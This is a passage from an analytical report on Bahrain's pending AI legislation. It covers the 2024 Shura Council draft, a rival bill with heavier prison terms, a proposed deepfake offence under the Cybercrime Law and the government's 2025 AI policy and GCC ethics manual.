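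The main weakness of a sandbox is that it usually regulates only the companies that join. A forger would not apply to join. The foreign chatbot and the bus company's software would remain available without a supervised trial unless another law required testing. A sandbox also would not settle who pays after an accident outside the trial. It could help Bahrain write better rules for new products, but it could not replace rules on liability, discrimination or criminal misuse.

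The sponsors could have accepted a sandbox and kept their draft. The AI Unit could have let students and small companies test low-risk systems without a full licence, which would have removed one of the licensing scheme's worst effects.

### Whether clear rules would attract companies

In his Al Ayam interview, Al Shehabi argued that clear rules attract AI companies. He gave the interview as the proposal was going to the government, so he was not replying to the letter. According to The Daily Tribune's summary, he said the AI Unit would protect investors as well as the public, and he expected AI to transform finance, logistics, healthcare, tourism and other sectors.

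A company may hesitate to sell a medical AI system if it cannot tell who will pay for a mistake. A clear liability rule would let it buy insurance and set a price. A hospital might also be more willing to buy a system that an official body had examined.

But the argument depends on clear rules, and the government had identified basic terms that were unclear. The draft would also add a fifth law to the four that companies already had to follow, without simplifying any of them. Al Shehabi is not reported to have named any company that had stayed away from Bahrain for lack of an AI law, or any country that had gained investment by passing one. The United Arab Emirates hoped to lead the world in AI while relying mainly on voluntary guidelines, so its government evidently did not think it needed a comprehensive law first.

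The draft's territorial limit is an even bigger problem for his argument. If the government read it correctly, a developer that opened an office in Manama would need a Bahraini licence and could face fines or closure, while a competitor serving the same customers over the internet from Dubai would not need one. The draft would have given a company choosing between the two cities a reason to choose Dubai.

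## What has happened to the draft since

In early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the Shura Council's vote, the 2024 draft still appeared to be before the Council of Representatives. Reports up to November 2026 mention no committee report on it, no vote by the elected members and no ratification by the King. Members of parliament have meanwhile proposed a separate AI law with prison terms of up to ten years and a new offence of making deepfakes. They have also mentioned a comprehensive AI law in preparation, which may be the 2024 draft.

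### The draft's progress through parliament

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), a world body of national parliaments, gives the most explicit statement of the draft's status. Its *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) lists the draft as "currently being reviewed by the Council of Representatives". The IPU, which gets its information from parliaments, last updated the page on 25 May 2026, but Bahrain was not among the seven countries whose entries it added or changed that month. The newest event in the Bahraini entry dates from November 2025, and the line about the review could be older still, so it is better evidence of the draft's status in 2025 than in May 2026.

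On 23 July 2026, Dalal Al Zayed, who co-sponsored the draft and chaired the committee that reviewed it, described an AI bill to the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad. According to *الزايد لـ “البلاد”: سحب الترخيص أبرز عقوبات إساءة استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the bill had a chapter of administrative and criminal penalties, including warnings, rising fines and loss of a licence. The newspaper used *mashru' qanun*, the Arabic term for a bill, rather than the term for a members' proposal. If it chose the term carefully, the government had drafted the bill by then.

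Al Zayed listed the same three administrative penalties as the 2024 draft, but she said the daily fine would rise with the seriousness of the violation, whereas the draft raises it when someone repeats a violation within three years. Someone may have amended the text, or the newspaper may have summarised it loosely.

On 11 October 2026, the Gulf Daily News described a new law as "under debate" in a picture caption, but opened the article by saying that Bahrain "could look into international experience" to build a flexible legal framework. The opening suggests that legislators had not settled even the general approach.

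A vote on the draft would probably have made the news, since Bahraini newspapers cover much smaller matters. For example, Akhbar Al Khaleej's *إحالة اقتراح شوري بالتدرج في العقوبات على المؤسسات الصحية الخاصة إلى الحكومة* (2026) reports at length on the Shura Council's decision on 8 November 2026 to send the government a proposal on graduated penalties for private clinics and hospitals. A lack of press coverage is still weaker evidence than checking the Official Gazette, where the government would have to publish the law.

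The November sitting also bears on whether the draft could expire. Parliament's sixth term began in December 2022 and would normally end after four years, with elections shortly before. Akhbar Al Khaleej described the session that closed in mid-2026 as the term's fourth, and expected committees to bring unfinished proposals to the council in the next session. The constitution lets the King extend the term by up to two years, and he had probably done so, since the council was sitting again in November. An extension should not affect pending bills, because the same members stay in office.

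The 2024 draft does not lapse at the end of a term, but it might not survive an election. The rule that keeps it from lapsing concerns members' proposals and does not settle whether a bill already before the Council of Representatives would carry over to a newly elected chamber.

### Mohammed Al Ahmed's separate proposal

In early 2025, The Daily Tribune's *10-year jail term for ‘misusing’ AI* reported on a text that it called Bahrain's first law to rein in AI. This was a separate proposal from Mohammed Al Ahmed, a member of the Council of Representatives, and it differs from the 2024 draft in almost every important respect. A reader who remembered the headlines of April 2024 could easily have taken it for a harsher version of that draft.

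| | 2024 draft | Al Ahmed's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Five appointed members of the Shura Council | An elected member of the Council of Representatives |
| Structure | 38 articles in seven chapters | Five sections |
| Regulator | AI Unit, in a ministry still to be named | National Centre for Artificial Intelligence, under the Interior Ministry |
| Permission | Licence to program, process, develop or sell AI | Licence for developers and service providers, and approval of each system before release |
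| Automated decisions | No decision on life, liberty or bodily integrity may rest solely on AI | No AI decision affecting people's rights without human oversight |
| Prison terms | Up to three years for tampering and deception; at least three for incitement, according to press reports | Up to five years for spreading falsehoods, tampering with data or assisting online crime; up to ten years at most |

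Approving every system would be a much larger task than licensing the people who make them. A hospital updating its X-ray software might have to wait for the National Centre to examine the new version, unless the rules exempted updates. Al Ahmed wanted Bahrain to become a regional centre for AI development, and a queue for approvals would make that harder.

His choice of regulator is also a problem because the centre would sit under the Interior Ministry, which runs the police, and would decide whether the police could use a program that scores suspects. The centre could also amend legal standards as technology changed. The harsher sentences would apply to deliberate fraud, privacy violations, financial crime and "other breaches identified by regulators". Read literally, the last phrase would let officials add to the list of serious crimes without a vote in parliament.

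The rule on automated decisions is better than its counterpart in the 2024 draft. It covers finance, law and health, so if a bank's software refused a customer a loan, she could insist that a person had supervised the decision. The 2024 draft would not help her, because a loan does not concern life, liberty or bodily integrity.

Al Ahmed defended the proposal by saying that Bahrain had no laws covering AI. No statute dealt with AI specifically, but the government had already named four that covered some of the same conduct. The Legislative and Legal Affairs Committee of the Council of Representatives was due to discuss his text, but later reports do not mention what it decided. The bill Al Zayed described in July 2026 is unlikely to be Al Ahmed's, because its warnings, rising fines and loss of a licence follow those in the 2024 draft.

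### The comprehensive law said to be in preparation

In early 2026, Ali Al Rumaihi, who chairs the Shura Council's foreign affairs, defence and national security committee, said Bahrain was preparing comprehensive legislation on AI, according to the Gulf Daily News. In a debate soon afterwards, he said only that such a law might be under consideration. In June, Al Zayed told the Gulf Daily News that Bahrain planned to issue an AI law drawing on "the European framework and the Arab model law".

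Neither is reported to have named a drafter, given a timetable or explained what would happen to the 2024 draft. Al Zayed may have made her remark in connection with an online IPU session that month, which The Daily Tribune's *AI Strengthens Legislative Efficiency, Bahrain Tells IPU* described. She spoke there about how parliaments use AI, for example to find comparable laws in other countries, so her audience had no particular reason to ask about a bill's progress.

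The planned law is more likely to be a revision of the 2024 draft than a new text to replace it. Only a month after speaking of a planned law, Al Zayed described a bill with the same administrative penalties as the draft, and she would have had little reason to promote that bill if someone else was writing its replacement. However, a new text could have kept the same penalties, and nobody has published a version that would settle the question.

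The draft would change considerably if its drafters closely followed the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk. The Act bans a few uses, imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems such as many medical devices, requires some others to disclose that people are dealing with AI, and leaves most software alone. A Bahraini law built this way could regulate a hospital's X-ray software without requiring a licence from a student who trains a program to read handwritten numbers. IPU reports that the Act's risk-based approach has also influenced legislation in Morocco, Peru and Türkiye.

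Al Zayed's July description still included loss of a licence, however, so the licensing scheme had apparently survived. Adding European duties without narrowing that scheme would give companies two sets of obligations and would not help the student. The Arab model law does not bind the drafters either, because it is a template that states may copy, adapt or ignore.

Gulf governments may also prefer to act together, as Bassam Albinmohamed urged in the 2024 debate. In September 2026, an Akhbar Al Khaleej headline quoted the politician Ahmed Al Salloom on a Gulf move to develop AI legislation (*أحمد السلوم*, 2026). The prospect of a common text would give Bahrain's legislators another reason to wait.

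### The proposed deepfake offence

A deepfake is a realistic picture, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows people saying or doing things they never said or did. In November 2025, five members of the Shura Council proposed making harmful deepfakes a specific crime by adding Article 10 *bis* to the Cybercrime Law of 2014.

According to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain Moves to Criminalize AI Misuse in Deepfake and Defamation Cases*, the proposed provision would apply to anyone who produces or falsifies audio or visual material with the intent to circulate it, if this exposes others to contempt, harms a family's reputation or serves an unlawful purpose. The penalty would be prison, a fine of BD3,000 to BD10,000, or both.

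Al Zayed, Jamal Fakhro and Mohammed Ali Hassan signed both this proposal and the 2024 draft. The Daily Tribune named Ali Al Shuwakhi and Khalid Al Musallam as the other two sponsors, but the Gulf Daily News reported that Ali Al Shehabi, the lead sponsor of the 2024 draft, led the group. One newspaper probably confused the two men named Ali. Either way, at least three sponsors of the 2024 draft now wanted a separate ban on manipulated recordings, although the draft already contained one. They would have had less reason to ask for it if they had expected the draft to pass soon.

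The proposed article is narrower than the draft's ban because it covers only fakes that do some harm or serve an unlawful purpose. It would not apply to a newspaper that used AI to shorten a recorded interview fairly. It might still apply to a satirist who faked a minister making an absurd promise, since a court could decide that the fake exposed the minister to contempt even if it was labelled as a joke.

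The wording that both newspapers gave requires only that the maker of manipulated content intend to share it, so police could arrest a blackmailer who had made a video but not yet sent it. The Gulf Daily News also described the article as penalising the "creation and dissemination" of such content, which might suggest instead that the maker would have to share it.

The Gulf Daily News reported in November 2025 that the Shura Council had approved the proposal "in principle". This probably meant only that the council had sent it to committee, because Al Rumaihi's committee then examined it and, in early 2026, advised the council to reject it.

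#### The committee's reasons

Al Rumaihi's main reason was that existing law already punished the harm. He cited Articles 290, 364 and 370 of the Penal Code and Article 23 of the Cybercrime Law, which applies ordinary penalties to crimes committed by computer. He also argued that criminal law should depend on what someone did and what harm followed, not on the tool used, and that any new rule Bahrain needed belonged in the Penal Code or the comprehensive AI law.

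The committee's last suggestion, that members leave deepfakes to a comprehensive AI law, is hard to reconcile with the government's position. Ministers had told parliament that such a law was largely unnecessary because existing laws were good enough, so members who followed both pieces of advice would have passed neither a separate deepfake law nor a comprehensive one.

Gulf Daily News' *Intense debate over proposal on misuse of deepfake technology* reported the sponsors' answers in the debate. Fakhro said the Penal Code's privacy articles dealt with real acts, while deepfakes show events that never took place. Al Shehabi said no article explicitly addressed the behaviour and that neighbouring countries had passed specific laws.

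Fakhro's distinction was too broad. Akhbar Al Khaleej's *«الداخلية»: التشريعات النافذة تجرّم أفعال التزييف العميق ولا حاجة إلى نصوص جديدة* (2026) summarised a written opinion that the Interior Ministry gave the committee in November 2026. According to the ministry, Article 370 covers making or passing on fake conversations, pictures and films that show a person in an indecent situation. Articles 364 to 366 deal with defamation and insult, so they would probably cover a fake video of a shopkeeper taking a bribe. The Justice Ministry agreed and also cited a 2025 Penal Code amendment on violations of privacy.

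The ministries have the better argument here, because the new article would mainly help when someone makes a harmful fake and the police find it before anyone else sees it. The Interior Ministry warned that the article could also make it harder to distinguish between privacy offences, defamation and insult, leaving prosecutors to argue about which article applied.

The committee's objection about evidence is weaker. Its rapporteur, Ali Al Aradi, said deepfake-detection software was not reliable enough for criminal trials, and that a specific offence could prolong investigations. But if the shopkeeper sued or complained under the existing defamation law, the court might still have to decide whether the video was real. Under either law, investigators could look for the original footage, working files on the suspect's computer or proof that the shopkeeper was elsewhere, and a prosecutor would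 struggle without any of these.

Both sides also cited the Interior Ministry's statement that it had recorded no deepfake cases in Bahrain. The committee took this to show that there was no urgent need, while Fakhro called the proposal "preventive legislation". Prevention is a fair aim, but a new article deters people only if it forbids something that was not already punishable.

#### The vote and the return to committee

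Of the 35 members present, 32 voted to return the proposal to the committee. Ibtisam Al Dallal opposed the proposal and two members did not vote. The council therefore refused to reject the proposal but did not approve it. During the debate, Al Zayed suggested extending the penalties to people who knowingly share defamatory material, and the committee could now consider this suggestion.

The two ministries' opinions, reported on 6 November, gave the committee much the same advice it had received before the debate. The Interior Ministry said it shared the sponsors' aims but asked them to reconsider and to rely on the existing articles. At the end of June 2026, Akhbar Al Khaleej still listed the proposal among three that committees were studying. Reports up to then do not mention a second vote by the council.

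### The policy and ethics manual now in use

While these texts are pending, Bahrain has a national policy on AI, which ministers could adopt without a vote in parliament. The Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA) announced it on 27 July 2025 at the direction of the interior minister, who chairs the ministerial committee on information technology. The policy is also known in English as the General Policy for the Use of Artificial Intelligence, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain launches national AI policy*.

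The policy mainly concerns the state's own use of AI. iGA's *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025) lists the policy's intended users as decision-makers, legislators, and officials and employees who develop digital services in government bodies. The policy is also meant to support researchers, training organisations and residents who use government services online. Its four pillars are legal compliance, AI adoption, public education, and local and international cooperation.

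The announcement mentions no licence, inspector or fine. It emphasises compliance with existing rules, including the data protection law, the law protecting state documents and the government's open data policy. A ministry could presumably discipline a clerk who ignored the policy and pasted a citizen's file into a public chatbot. A clerk at a private insurer who did the same with a customer's file might break the data protection law, but the policy does not appear to bind her employer.

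Along with the policy, the iGA adopted an ethics manual from the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), the regional bloc of Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Bahrain developed the 14-page guidelines, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the government portal Bahrain.bh. They set out principles including human autonomy, safe and reliable systems, non-discrimination and privacy, and recommend ways to put each into practice.

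The manual also calls for respect for Islamic principles and Gulf identity, much as the 2024 draft would require AI developers to respect Islam and national unity. The terms are equally vague in both, but that does less harm in guidance than in a law with fines and prison terms.

For people outside government, the rules are therefore close to what they were before April 2024. A student can train a model without a licence, and a company can sell one without registering with an AI Unit. If a private bus company's software cut services to one sect's districts, passengers could cite the manual's non-discrimination principle in a complaint, but they would have to rely on another law to sue the company.
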